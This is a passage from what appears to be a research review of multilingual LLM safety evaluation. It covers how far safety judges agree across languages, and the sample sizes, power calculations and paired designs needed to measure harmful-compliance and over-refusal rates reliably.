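For MSafeTemp, Neuwinger and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, with two others on a sample deliberately chosen to include many answers it had labelled harmful. Of 2,496 answers to harmful prompts, Safeguard labelled 1,134 harmful and Llama-3.3-70B labelled 552 harmful. These two judges agreed on 74.4% of the answers, compared with 52.6% expected by chance given those totals, so kappa is (74.4 − 52.6) / (100 − 52.6), or 0.46.

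The next table breaks kappa down by language group. For harmless prompts, the judges had to decide whether the model had refused.

| Second judge and type of prompt | English | High-resource | Mid-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, harmful prompts | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, harmful prompts | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, harmless prompts | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

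Agreement between judges drops most from English to the other languages. Among those other languages, agreement with Llama Guard is lower still for lower-resource languages, but agreement with Llama-3.3-70B hardly changes. Recognising a refusal is much easier than recognising harm, so over-refusal rates are probably more reliable than harmful-compliance rates. However, the comparison measures consistency between judges, and all three could make the same mistake in Yoruba.

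The judges disagreed mostly because Safeguard was stricter. It counted partly compliant answers as harmful, as well as information with both harmless and harmful uses. Llama-3.3-70B rated more than half of the answers that Safeguard had labeled harmful as acceptable. Harmful compliance that levels off at 2% under one judge might therefore level off at 1% under another.

Agreement between Safeguard and Llama Guard also fell during training, from a kappa of 0.53 before training to 0.35 after SFT and 0.27 after DPO. Kappa tends to fall when one label becomes rare, even if the judges are just as accurate, but either way the scores are hardest to check where harmful compliance levels off.

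The large effects remained when the judge changed. Harmful compliance fell from the original models to the final ones by 8 to 14 points with Safeguard as the judge and by 6.5 to 17 points with the others. Differences of less than 2 points did not appear consistently across judges. The gap in Apertus between trained languages (1.1%) and held-out ones (2.3%) is within that range.

### How many test prompts a comparison needs

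Even a perfect judge leaves sampling error. If a model answers a share p of n independent prompts harmfully, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

At a harmful-answer rate of 5%, the margin of error is 2.4 points with MultiJail's 315 prompts per language and 1.1 points with the 1,400 in the RefusEU test. The formula doesn't work when a test finds no harmful answers. In that case, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the true rate at 3/n, where n is the number of prompts. After training, Apertus gave no harmful answers to about 160 Hausa requests with local references, but its true rate could still be close to 2%.

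Comparing two doses takes more prompts than measuring one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For 5% and 3%, the sum in brackets is 0.0766 and the squared difference is 0.0004, so n is about 1,500 prompts per arm. Distinguishing 10% from 5% requires only about 430. With MultiJail's 315 prompts, a study could reliably distinguish 5% from about 11% or about 1%, but not from rates between those two. Small tests are therefore adequate for measuring the steep part of a curve, but they locate the saturation point poorly because that depends on differences of 1 or 2 percentage points.

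These figures assume independent prompts. MSafeTemp's HarmBench test has up to 15 versions of each of 200 requests, or 3,000 prompts per language. A model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse the others, so the extra versions add less information than new requests would. If the correlation between versions were 0.5, the 3,000 prompts would be worth

3,000 / (1 + 14 × 0.5) = 375

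independent ones. To allow for this, Neuwinger and colleagues calculated their margins by resampling whole requests together with all their versions. For Llama-3.3-70B, which did worse in English than in translation, the 95% range was 8.5% to 18.0% on the 200 original English requests and 4.5% to 6.1% on the translations. That difference is too large to be sampling error.

### Repeated training runs and paired prompts

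Testing a model on more prompts doesn't show how much its harmful compliance rate would change if researchers trained it again. The order of the examples and other random choices differ between runs, so the final rate may differ too. If repeated runs with the same number of safety examples vary with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, a comparison of two single runs would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points, even with unlimited test prompts. With five runs for each number of examples, the margin would shrink to about 2.5 points.

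Neuwinger and colleagues used a single random seed, so their margins don't include variation between seeds, which could also explain the 70B model's jump in Polish in the RefusEU experiment. The English curve from Pham and colleagues is so smooth partly because it averages ten draws at each dose.

Testing both models on the same prompts makes a test of the same size more sensitive, because only prompts that one model refuses and the other answers harmfully count towards the difference. Suppose 3% of prompts get a harmful answer only at the lower dose and 1% only at the higher one, so the rates differ by 2 points. Detecting that difference takes about 780 prompts with pairing, instead of 1,500 without it. The gain disappears if one model's failures are unrelated to the other's.

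Pairing also works across languages. Neuwinger and colleagues compared translated requests with local ones by taking the difference within each of 58 languages. They could detect an average difference of only a quarter of a point in Qwen3.5-27B because the difference had the same direction in 51 of the languages.

Measuring the curve at a zero dose and four nonzero doses would take 45 training runs per language, with a safety arm and a control arm at each nonzero dose and five runs per condition. Comparing Tajik with English would take 90. This is feasible for small models, since Hawkins and colleagues trained about 350 of them.
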